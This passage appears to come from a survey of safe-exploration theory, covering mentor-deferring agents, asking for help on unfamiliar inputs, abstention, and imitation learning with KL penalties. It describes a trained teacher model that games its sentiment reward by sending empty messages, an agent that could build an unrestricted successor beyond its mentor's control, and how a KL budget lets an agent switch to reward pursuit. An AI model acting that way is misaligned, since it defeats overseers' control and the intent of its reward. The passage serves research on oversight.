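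The rate omits large constants. The underlying theorem bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps. Each shortfall is at most 1, so this sum can never exceed T, and a bound larger than T adds no information. One term of the bound is 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3). With L = 999, this term alone is larger than T until about step 2 · 10^20, so the theorem guarantees nothing about performance before then, although an agent could do well much sooner.

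### What the mentors' time costs

Mentors also have to take many of the steps. The figures here are calculated from the rollout schedule with γ = 0.99, not measured in an experiment. Near step one million, the agent starts a rollout with probability 1% at each step when it is in control, so it acts for about 100 steps on average before a mentor takes over for 230. Mentors therefore take about 70% of the steps (230 out of 330). In general, if rollouts start with probability η(t) and last H(t) steps, the mentor's share is η(t)H(t)/(1 + η(t)H(t)).

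| Step | Chance of starting a rollout | Length of a rollout | Share of the discounted future it covers | Share of steps taken by mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 10% | 115 steps | 69% | 92% |
| One million | 1% | 230 steps | 90% | 70% |
| One billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 97% | 26% |
| One trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 99% | 4% |

The steps on which a mentor takes over because the value has fallen to −1 come on top of this.

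If each step lasts one second, the agent reaches step one million after 12 days and step one billion after 32 years, when human mentors would still be doing a quarter of the work. A more patient agent needs more of their time because its rollouts have to cover a longer horizon. With γ = 0.999, the rollouts are ten times as long, and mentors do 96% of the work near step one million, 78% near one billion and 32% near one trillion.

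The mentors may be computer programs that are inexpensive to run, in which case the main drawback of letting them act is the reward that the agent gives up. If the mentor earns 0.1 less per step than the agent would, the rollouts near step one million lower the average reward by about 0.07 per step. Designers could also schedule fewer rollouts. Making η(t) ten times smaller would reduce the mentors' share of steps near step one million from 70% to 19%, but it would make the allowance for what the agent has not learned 100 times as large.

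### What remains unsolved

Neither agent is practical to run as defined over a rich list of world models. No algorithm can decide in every case whether the Golden Handcuffs agent's value has fallen to −1, because the agent considers all programs, including some that never finish. Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by putting time limits on their models, but the resulting agent would still be extremely slow. michaelcohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary, a second program that searches for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. He also warns that such shortcuts may ruin the safety results, and counts this among his reasons for "pessimism about pessimism". Golden Handcuffs suggests that neural networks, which may favour simple explanations in a similar way, could replace exact calculation, but experiments will have to show whether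 performance and safety can be balanced well enough for real tasks.

Neither agent can distinguish good unprecedented events from bad ones. Curing a disease that no mentor could cure would be unprecedented, and if that event has a short description, a large L keeps Golden Handcuffs from causing it. Both agents can still surpass their mentors by using familiar actions more consistently, as in the coin example. The designers suggest adding more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can prove that such mentors are safe.

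All the guarantees about catastrophe assume that mentors don't cause it. As with Mentee, this assumption has to hold even in situations the mentor did not create. For example, a pilot who has never crashed may still crash a plane that someone else has put into a steep dive. The rule that protects the agent from its own ignorance also makes it call the mentor at the most difficult moments, when every option looks bad.

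The Golden Handcuffs agent could also build a successor that lacks its restrictions. The agent plans as if no mentor will ever take over, so it has no direct reason to prevent a takeover. But it might create another program for some other purpose, and a mentor who then took control of the agent could be unable to stop the new program. The guarantee about unprecedented events would prevent this if a short program could detect the creation of such a successor in the agent's history. The detector might have to be long, because ordinary software can be hard to tell from a dangerous successor, and each additional bit would again double the L that the designers need.

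## Asking for help when an input is unfamiliar

The mentor-assisted agents described so far use a prior over world models to decide when to defer. Plaut and colleagues' agent does not use such a prior. It remembers situations in which it has asked its mentor what to do, and asks again when the current one is too far from them. They prove that, under certain conditions, this rule keeps the agent almost as safe as its mentor while it asks less and less often.

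### Multiplying the chances

At each step t the agent receives an input x, such as an X-ray image, and takes an action a. Let p_t(x, a) be the chance that this action causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through T steps without a catastrophe is then the product

p_1(x_1, a_1) · p_2(x_2, a_2) · … · p_T(x_T, a_T),

and the agent's goal is to make this product as large as possible. Each factor already assumes that nothing has gone wrong so far, so the multiplication is correct even if the risks at different steps are related.

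A low average risk per step can hide a high risk of catastrophe. If each of 10,000 steps carries a 0.01% risk, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%. To keep the total risk at 1%, the agent must keep the risk per step to about one in a million. The average risk is also 0.01% if 9,999 steps are safe and one is certain to be fatal.

Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's, both computed for the inputs the agent meets. A regret of 0.01 means the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 99% of the mentor's. Subtracting one product from the other would be too lenient when the task is dangerous even for the mentor. If the mentor survives with probability 0.001 and the agent with probability 0.000001, the difference is only about 0.001, although the agent is a thousand times less likely to survive.

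The agent never observes p_t and learns only from the mentor's answers, so its behaviour doesn't depend on which kind of harm counts as a catastrophe. The guarantee therefore holds at the same time for every kind of harm that satisfies the assumptions.

### Local generalisation

To act alone, the agent has to apply advice about one input to another. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works for inputs that are close together, and call the assumption local generalisation. Let m(x) be the mentor's action for input x. For some constant L, all inputs x and x′ and every step t,

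|p_t(x, m(x)) − p_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. The first term is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent does what the mentor would do now. The second is the chance if it uses the advice it got for x′.

Suppose the mentor, a doctor, said that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray could be ignored, and the next patient has a similar spot of 3.1 mm. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, ignoring the second spot is at most one percentage point riskier than doing what the doctor would do.

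If the mentor always picks the safest action, the assumption follows from a more familiar one, that the safety of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance. Moving from x′ to x can make the mentor's choice for x′ less safe by at most L times the distance, and can make another action safer by at most the same amount, so using the old advice loses at most 2L times the distance. The rover in Turchetta and colleagues' work relied on a similar limit, but unlike this agent, it had to know L.

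### Why a few questions are not enough

Local generalisation and a mentor are not enough to keep the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret grows without limit as T increases. This is true even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, in which case the agent's chance of avoiding one goes to zero.

The proof uses two actions and inputs drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. It divides this range into f equal sections. In each section, one action is always safe. The other is safe at the section's borders and becomes riskier towards the middle, where its risk is L/(2f), the most that local generalisation allows. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is the safe one, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

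If the agent asks no questions in most sections of the line, it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of L/(4f), where f is the number of sections. More sections make each mistake less harmful, and with f = T the risks add up to only L/8. With too few sections, the agent can ask once in each and learn everything. To keep the total risk high, the proof uses a number in between, the square root of the product of T and the number of questions. The table applies this to L = 1 and an agent that asks √T questions.

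| Steps | Questions | Sections | Approximate chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 32% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 31,600 | 2% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 in 240,000 |

Each row has a different environment, and an agent could eventually learn any one of them, since 10,000 questions are more than enough for 1,000 sections. By the theorem, no number of questions that grows more slowly than T is enough for all environments, because a longer run may come with an environment divided into more sections. A guarantee requires limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be.

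### Two measures of complexity

Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent has a list of policies, possibly infinite, that includes the mentor's. They use two standard measures of how hard it is to learn from such a list.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the list contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, suppose the list contains, for every cutoff size, the policy that operates on spots above the cutoff and ignores smaller ones. Its VC dimension is 1 because it contains a policy for either action on a single spot, but no policy that operates on the smaller of two spots and ignores the larger. In the construction with the sections, the mentor could have any combination of actions across the f sections, so the VC dimension is f and grows without limit.

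The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing inputs one at a time. It is infinite for the cutoff policies, because the opponent can always present a spot halfway between the largest one known to be harmless and the smallest one known to need an operation, and declare the learner's answer wrong.

An opponent who can't place inputs so precisely is less of a problem. Inputs are "σ-smooth" if each comes from a distribution that gives no region more than 1/σ times the probability it would have under a uniform distribution. After 20 halvings, the gap that must contain the cutoff is about a millionth of the range. If σ = 0.1, an input falls into that gap at most about once in 100,000 steps on average.

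The guarantee requires either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension with smoothed inputs. The same conditions allow the average loss to go to zero in ordinary online learning, where mistakes are never catastrophic.

### The algorithm

The agent combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a check on distance. The learning algorithm is Hedge, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997. It gives each policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that turn out to be wrong. If the list is infinite, the agent first replaces it with a finite list that approximates it. It also starts with an empty memory of questions and answers. Let n be the number of dimensions of the input, meaning how many numbers describe it, and let ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)). At each step the agent does the following:

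1. With probability 1/√(εT), it asks the mentor whether or not the input is familiar. It lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer, and adopts one that fits the answer best.
2. If it did not ask, it draws a policy at random, with chances proportional to the weights.
3. It looks up the action that this policy proposes, and finds the nearest input in its memory for which the mentor chose that same action.
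4. If the nearest such input is farther away than ε^(1/n), or there is none, the agent gets the mentor's answer, follows it and stores it in its memory together with the input.
5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The third step matters because an action can be unfamiliar even in a familiar situation. Suppose the robot at the one-way door is in world B, and the mentor has told it to stay. Its input is now the same at every step. If Hedge proposes staying, the robot finds a stored answer at distance zero and stays. If Hedge proposes leaving, the robot finds no nearby case in which the mentor left, so it asks, and it leaves only if the mentor chooses to leave. Kosoy's agent needed up to 44 delegated steps at the same door because its advisor acted at random, whereas this mentor follows a fixed policy that gives the same answer every time.

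Hedge limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the distance check limits the risk each of these mistakes adds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over T steps in n dimensions the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes, each adding a risk of at most L · T^(−2/(2n+1)). With one dimension and a million steps, that is about 100 mistakes at a risk of at most 0.0001 · L each, or 0.01 · L in total. With a billion steps, it is about 1,000 mistakes at a risk of at most 0.000001 · L each, or 0.001 · L in total. The total falls because the distance limit tightens faster than the number of mistakes grows.

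### The guarantee

Let d be whichever of the two dimensions is finite, p₀ the mentor's lowest chance of avoiding catastrophe at any step, and D the largest distance between any two inputs that occur. For two actions, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(d · L)/(σ · p₀) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

and the expected number of questions is at most of the order of

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · [(d/σ) · log T + E(Dⁿ)].

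If the Littlestone dimension is finite, neither formula depends on σ. If there are more than two actions, both formulas are multiplied by the number of actions. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but p₀ must be above zero. Plaut and colleagues think that a dangerous application should perhaps not go ahead without a mentor who is almost always safe.

The regret goes to zero, but the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of steps, T. Even when no inputs are unfamiliar, the agent asks for help at random on a fraction T^(−1/(4n+2)) of steps.

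| Dimensions of the input | Steps with a random question in a million-step run | Length of run at which the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10^6 steps |
| 2 | 25% | 10^10 steps |
| 5 | 53% | 10^22 steps |
| 10 | 72% | 10^42 steps |

Computation is another obstacle, because the agent has to keep a weight for every policy on its finite list. Under the VC condition, the list may need up to (41/ε)^d policies, which is about 170 billion for a single input dimension, a VC dimension of 2 and a million steps. Plaut and colleagues hope to avoid this with techniques from ordinary online learning that don't need such a list.

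They don't know whether a finite VC dimension is enough when an opponent chooses the inputs freely. For one-dimensional inputs, they have a second algorithm that succeeds against such an opponent in some of these cases, including the cutoff policies. It divides the line into short intervals, asks for help once in each, and uses the answer for the whole interval. When many inputs fall into the same interval, it splits the interval in half and asks again. The opponent can still force repeated mistakes near the cutoff, but they happen in ever shorter intervals, where they do less and less harm. For a cutoff policy on the line from 0 to 1 and a million steps, one setting of this algorithm adds a total risk of at most 0.004 · L and asks at most 158,000 questions. The ordinary theory counts every mistake as equally bad, and by that standard no algorithm can learn the cutoff policies against such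 an opponent.

### When actions change what comes next

This guarantee compares the agent's actions with what the mentor would do on the same inputs. If an agent drives a car onto an icy mountain road where even the mentor would be in danger, its regret doesn't include the decision to go there. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the agent does anything useful. Plaut and colleagues therefore left open the problem of finding an agent that earns nearly as much reward as its mentor, and needs to ask less and less often, in environments with irreversible actions and no resets.

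*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut and three co-authors, first version 2025, journal version 2026) solves this problem under similar assumptions. The environment is now a Markov decision process that may have infinitely many states. Regret compares the mentor's run with a separate run by the agent from the same starting point. As in Kosoy's regret bound, the agent therefore gets no credit for behaving well inside a trap.

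The agent works much as before, with a distance limit of T^(−1/(n+1)), and it asks questions at random on a share T^(−1/(2n+2)) of steps. This share is smaller than before, but in a million-step run it is still 3% for one dimension and 53% for ten. Any learning algorithm with a suitable guarantee can replace Hedge.

Local generalisation must now also hold for the next state. If the agent in state s uses the advice it got in s′, the probabilities of the next state may differ from those under the mentor's own choice in s by at most L times the distance between s and s′. The difference is measured in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes.

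High reward follows from this by an argument about when the two runs part. The agent and the mentor start in the same state. As long as the agent takes the mentor's action, the next state has the same probabilities in both runs. When the agent makes a mistake in a familiar state, the chance that the runs part is at most L times the distance limit. Once they have parted, the agent may lose up to 1 unit of reward at every later step. The total regret is therefore at most

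(number of mistakes) + T · (total chance that the runs part).

With one dimension, a million steps and L = 1, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 mistakes, each with at most a 0.1% chance of making the runs diverge. The total chance of divergence is about 3%, and the regret is about 32,000 out of a possible million.

In general, the regret grows no faster than L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ), which is slower than T. The number of questions grows at the same rate in T. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes this as the first such guarantee for environments with traps and infinitely many states. The agent never uses the rewards it receives, so it is guaranteed only to match the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can far outperform its advisor.

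### What the extension still assumes

The paper acknowledges three limitations. The agent has to observe the whole state, measure distances between states perfectly, and have the mentor's policy in its list of policies. The paper also acknowledges that the bounds are only barely sublinear when n is large, because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with questions. Data collected from the mentor beforehand could considerably reduce the number of questions.

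Some of the other conditions are also stricter than they look. If every action has a fixed result, the total variation distance between the outcomes of two actions is 1 whenever they lead to different states, even if those states are only a millimetre apart. The assumption then allows advice from another state to have a different result only if that state is at least 1/L away. Randomness in how the robot moves makes the assumption easier to satisfy.

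Under the VC condition, every next state must also be smoothed, which is hard to achieve with ordinary movement. Suppose a robot in a 100 m by 100 m yard moves at most one metre per step. Its next position always lies within about 0.03% of the yard's area, so relative to a uniform distribution over the yard, σ is at most about 0.0003 and 1/σ is over 3,000. For d = 1 and a million steps, the regret bound is then more than 200 times as large as it would be if the next position were equally likely to be anywhere in the yard.

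The theorem does not require a bounded environment, but the number of questions grows with Dⁿ. A robot that wanders at random on an open plain gets about √T away from its starting point, so Dⁿ grows as fast as T and the bound no longer limits the number of questions. This is reasonable, since a robot that keeps entering new territory should keep asking for help.

Both algorithms also need to know T in advance. Their designers suggest the usual remedy of restarting the algorithm with a planned length that doubles each time. But an agent that doesn't know T takes the same risk in its first steps however long it runs afterwards, so its total risk can't go to zero as T grows. If the risk is of falling into a trap, the regret grows in proportion to T. Starting with a long planned run would keep the risk small but wouldn't remove it.

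### Doing nothing when nobody can help

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a trained agent that has nobody to ask when it meets inputs unlike those it was trained on. For each input, the agent can commit, using its existing policy, or abstain, doing nothing. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. The agent sees a noisy reward only when it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

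The origin represents the most familiar input, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing earns a positive reward at the origin, and that reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so committing at distance 5 can't lose more than 5L. The agent uses this limit, instead of a mentor, to determine where a mistake would be small enough to tolerate.

The agent trusts only inputs within a distance of ln T from the origin and abstains everywhere else. It divides the trusted region into small cubes with side length T^(−1/(n+2)) and records the average reward in each. It commits in a cube until the data show that the reward there is negative, even allowing for noise and for differences within the cube, and then abstains there permanently. So it is pessimistic outside the trusted region and optimistic inside it. In a one-dimensional run of 500,000 steps,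 the region extends about 13 units in each direction and contains about 2,080 cubes.

If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + v) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where v is the variance of the noise. The first term is the loss from learning inside the trusted region. The second counts the inputs outside it, where the agent may miss a reward by abstaining. The share of inputs that far out goes to zero as T grows, so both terms grow more slowly than T. For the 500,000-step run, however, the first term alone is larger than T, so the bound gives no information at that length.

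Caution is necessary in this model. An agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret from that step alone if the average distance of the inputs is infinite, as it is for some distributions with many extreme values. Ordinary bandit algorithms always commit on their first step because they begin by trying every action once.

In some cases, caution can't help either. Suppose L = 1, the run lasts 1,000 steps and every input is at distance 1,000. Committing may always give 1 or always give −999, and, as at the one-way door, the agent can find out which only by committing. It loses 999 in the bad case if it ever commits, and misses 1,000 in the good case if it never does. Whatever the agent does, its regret is about 500 or more in one of the two cases, and this amount grows in proportion to T. Even one moderately familiar input might not help, because the agent may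 learn little from the reward there about the reward so far away.

Liaw and Plaut also ran small simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 steps. They compared their agent with a standard bandit algorithm that ignores unfamiliarity, using two distributions of inputs and two reward functions. The standard algorithm did well in three of the four combinations. It did very badly in the fourth, where extreme inputs were common and the reward fell with distance, while the cautious agent learned where to commit without a very large loss. Liaw and Plaut tested no other cautious algorithm because they found none that allowed a fair comparison.

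The trusted region does not grow when committing turns out well, unlike the safe region of Turchetta and colleagues. In the simulation where extreme inputs were common and committing always gave a reward of 1, about 4.8% of inputs lay outside the region. The agent abstained on these and so gave up about 24,000 units of reward in the longest run. Liaw and Plaut suggest letting good results expand the region. They also note that their agent must know L and the amount of noise, and that a long enough run can make up for any loss, so the model has no traps.

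The model also requires that doing nothing is always safe. That is true of a program that reads X-rays and can leave an image for a doctor to look at later, but not of a self-driving car on a motorway, which can't safely stop acting.

### When nearby inputs need different actions

All these agents assume that similar inputs are similarly dangerous. Nearby inputs can still have different best actions. Suppose a car is heading for a tree, and a mentor swerves left if the car is slightly left of the tree's centre and right if it is slightly right. The mentor's action changes abruptly at the centre, but either swerve avoids the tree there, so the action from one side also works just across the line. Local generalisation fails only if copying the action from one input to another can be much worse than taking the right action, however close the two inputs are.

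The theorem still applies when risk changes steeply. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and the wrong advice raises the risk by 50 percentage points, L has to be at least 50. With one-dimensional inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the mentor-assisted agent's total added risk is about 50 · T^(−1/3). That is 50% when T is a million steps, and it falls to 1% only when T reaches about 125 billion.

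No value of L is large enough when there is a sudden jump. Suppose all spots over 3 mm are dangerous and all smaller ones are harmless. The advice for a spot of 2.999 mm is then disastrous for one of 3.001 mm. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would treat these spots as far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the encoding. But only someone who already knows that the danger starts at 3 mm could supply distances that jump there, and the agent was supposed to learn this from its mentor.

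They also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. In their example, the mentor takes one action inside a single hidden section of the line and the other action everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice causes a catastrophe. This policy is simple, with a VC dimension of at most 2, and the inputs are evenly spread. But with a million steps, 1,000 questions and about 31,600 sections, the agent can ask in only about 3% of the sections. About 32 inputs fall into the hidden section, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 97%.

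In practice, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs would have to supply the distances. Plaut and colleagues say it is an open question whether the standard methods measure distance in a space where local generalisation holds. Overestimating distances only leads to extra questions, while underestimating them makes the agent act alone when it should ask. Designers could leave a margin for error by lowering the distance limit, but this quickly becomes impractical. Halving the limit doubles the number of stored answers needed to cover a line, and multiplies the number needed in ten dimensions by about 1,000.

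No distance threshold for asking helps if the input leaves out information that matters. Suppose two patients have identical X-rays showing a spot, but one has a medical history that makes the spot dangerous. A doctor who knew both histories would treat the patients differently, but the agent sees only the X-rays, so the distance between the two inputs is zero. If the agent saw the healthier patient first and learned to ignore the spot, it may ignore the second patient's spot without asking for help.

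## Imitating the expert instead of exploring

The agents in the previous section ask a mentor about unfamiliar inputs, and some never use their rewards. A designer can go further and have the agent do only what an expert would do in its place. This is imitation learning, where the expert is called a demonstrator. It fits the advice of Michael Cohen, one of Mentee's designers, who writes in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a person or some other trusted entity should explore for the agent.

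An imitator misses whatever the expert has not discovered. If the expert never touches the one-way door, the robot earns 0.5 per step forever, even in world A. According to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), adding a reward to an imitator amounts to reweighting what it already does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that without a reward, there is no reason to expect an imitator to exceed the ability of the people it copies.

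### How small errors grow

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behaviour cloning, which trains a program on recordings of the expert to predict what the expert would do in each state. The program then takes the action it predicts. It will make some errors, and each error changes the state it reaches next. For example, a driver who always keeps to the middle of the road never shows how to get back from the verge, so a program that drifts there has no example to follow.

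Let ε be the program's error rate on states the expert visits, and T the number of steps in the task. The program can expect to make Tε errors on those states. Each error may lead it somewhere unfamiliar, where it may go wrong on all the remaining steps, at most T of them. The extra loss is therefore at most T²ε. With one error in 10,000 steps, that limit is 1 step's worth of reward in a 100-step task and 100 steps' worth in a 1,000-step task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that in some problems the loss does grow with the square of T.

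Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains again.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the designer keeps the policy that does best in a final test.

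Optionally, the expert takes some of the actions in the early rounds.

If the expert can recover from any single wrong action with at most u extra loss, DAgger finds a policy whose total extra loss is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate on states the learners reached. With u = 2 and the same error rate as before, uTε is 0.2 for the 1,000-step task instead of 100.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's policy never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert labelled those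 states and later policies learned to get free.

So DAgger lets the learner explore, and the expert then labels the states it reached with the actions the expert would have taken. This works in a game that puts the kart back on the track after each fall. The advice comes too late if the learner has gone through the one-way door, because it can't go back. A trap like this can also make u as large as T, which brings the bound back to T²ε.

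### When copying is enough

Later work has shown that the quadratic loss is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse a version of behaviour cloning that chooses the policy under which the demonstrations are most probable. Suppose the expert's policy is on the learner's list, involves no chance, and does not change from step to step. With N policies on the list and n demonstrations, the extra loss is then at most of the order of

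T · ln N / n,

compared with T² · ln N / n in the older analysis. For a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, and leaving out constants, the new bound is about 1.4 units of reward. The old one is 138, more than the task has to offer.

The improvement comes from looking at whole demonstrations instead of single steps. The chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode is roughly ln N / n, or 1.4% in this example, and a departure loses at most T. The argument doesn't assume that mistakes can be repaired, so it also applies to environments with traps, though a 1.4% risk per episode may still be far too high if the trap is fatal.

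Foster and colleagues also prove that asking the expert questions during learning cannot improve on this without further assumptions about the policies. Asking can help if the expert follows a different rule at each step. If the expert acts partly at random, the quadratic loss can return. In tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the length of the task once they put rewards on a common scale. They still think cloning is probably unstable in practice, for reasons the usual assumptions leave out. The racing game may be an example, because its learner used a simple linear rule that probably could not reproduce a human's steering exactly.

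### Acting only where the plausible models agree

These results assume that each episode starts afresh. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption. It compares a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car.

Their imitator starts with a prior over possible demonstrator policies and updates it whenever the demonstrator acts. It ranks the policies by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller value keeps more policies. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in this plausible set gives it. These minimums add up to less than 1 if the policies disagree. With the remaining probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

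Suppose the robot at the one-way door considers two demonstrators equally likely, one who never leaves and one who leaves with probability 0.1 at each step. Between the two, the lower probability of staying is 0.9, and the lower probability of leaving is 0. So the robot stays on its own 90% of the time, asks the other 10%, and never leaves on its own initiative. If the demonstrator is the one who never leaves and α is 0.01, the robot drops the other from consideration after 44 questions, or about 440 steps, and stops asking.

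If w is the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy and there are A actions, the query bound is

E[θ_1³ + θ_2³ + θ_3³ + …] ≤ S, where S = A · (24/w + 12)/α³.

The probability of asking must therefore go to zero, though the imitator might never stop asking. For example, θ could fall as 1/√t, and the imitator would then ask about 2,000 questions in a million steps. By the bound, the expected number of questions in T steps is at most S^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For the robot at the door, S is 120 million, so this limit is below T only after 120 million steps, although the robot needs just 44 questions.

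The true policy stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator is to take it, so if the demonstrator would never do something, the imitator won't either.

The protection is much weaker for things the demonstrator does rarely. Counting questions, the imitator's total probability of an action can reach 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, and these factors multiply over time. If the demonstrator would cause some bad event within t steps with a very small probability p, the bound on the imitator's probability of causing it while the true policy remains plausible is roughly

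t² · S / (ln(1/p))³.

To bring this down to 1% for the robot over 1,000 steps, p would have to be around 10^(−99,400). No one could show that a human demonstrator is that reliable, so in practice the theorem is useful only for events the demonstrator never causes.

A simulation suggests that the imitator can do much better than its bounds. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, choosing four features at random with probabilities that suit each client. A client leaves if the choices start to look as if they were drawn with the wrong probabilities. The imitator considered 531,441 possible demonstrators, with α = 10^(−14). Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 questions, roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. The query bound would be uninformative here until about step 10^50.

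The theory assumes that the demonstrator's policy is on the list and that α is well below w, which the designers have to estimate. The bounds on what happens in the world also require that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. A person who becomes more careful or less attentive because the imitator has just asked for help would violate this requirement.

### Reward with a penalty for departing from the imitator

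Designers who want more than imitation can add a reward and limit how far the agent may depart from the imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, write that all leading language models of the time used this method. It measures the departure by the KL divergence,

KL(agent‖imitator) = E[ln(agent's probability / imitator's probability)],

where the expectation is over what the agent does. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the imitator gives some behaviour a probability q, an agent that always behaves that way uses ln(1/q) nats. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows the agent to make certain something that the imitator would do once in 22,000 times. With 20 nats, it is once in 485 million.

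This would be reassuring if the imitator were the expert, but the imitator only predicts what the expert would do. Suppose a person would never push the barrier at the lift shaft, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives pushing a probability of 0.001. An agent that always pushes is then only 6.9 nats away from the imitator, but infinitely far from the person. Training ensures that the imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever the person does, but not that it gives a tiny probability to everything the person avoids.

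The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that gives every computable policy some prior probability, and more to those with shorter programs. Let E be an event that has not happened before.

1. For each possible demonstrator, the imitator also considers a twin who behaves identically until E happens and then pursues reward as well as possible.
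2. Describing the twin takes only Δ extra bits. These cover a program that recognises E, the reward function, a number that encodes the target value, and a fixed amount of code for planning.
3. Before E, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data makes the twin less probable relative to the original.
4. Once E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief supports the pursuit of reward. The agent can switch to nearly optimal behaviour for at most Δ bits.

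Experience cannot refute the twin, just as it cannot refute the hell in a dogmatic prior. The switch counts against the agent only once, because the imitator assigns the new behaviour a higher probability as it continues. If Δ is 30 bits, about 21 nats are enough for the rest of the agent's life.

More training data hardly helps, because as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Other measures of distance can be worse. With a 1% limit on total variation, the agent could shift 1% of its probability to the action with the highest reward, even if the imitator were perfect and the expert would never take that action.

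### A teacher who learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, played the student and was also the imitator for the teacher. A second program rated how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (pieces of words) and had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats.

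With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the rating program scored as neutral, at 0.5. The first few empty messages used most of the budget, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, its behavior shifted the same way, but it could not keep sending empty messages as reliably.

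GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral or 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral or 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat or 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the 10-nat teacher was probably more than 10 nats away from real human behaviour. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the teacher sent empty messages about as often with a 10-nat budget and more often with a 20-nat budget. A small average departure per token is therefore a poor sign of safety.

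The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent using its budget to switch to simple behaviour that is rare in people, but not that behaviour with nearly maximal reward is generally simple. Nothing catastrophic happened. The experiment was also small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

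Their remedy is to replace the ordinary imitator with the cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns it. As long as the true demonstrator is in the plausible set, this probability is never higher than the demonstrator's own. The agent then diverges from the cautious imitator at least as much as from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first divergence also limits the second. If even one plausible model assigns zero probability to the demonstrator pushing the barrier, pushing it exceeds any finite limit.

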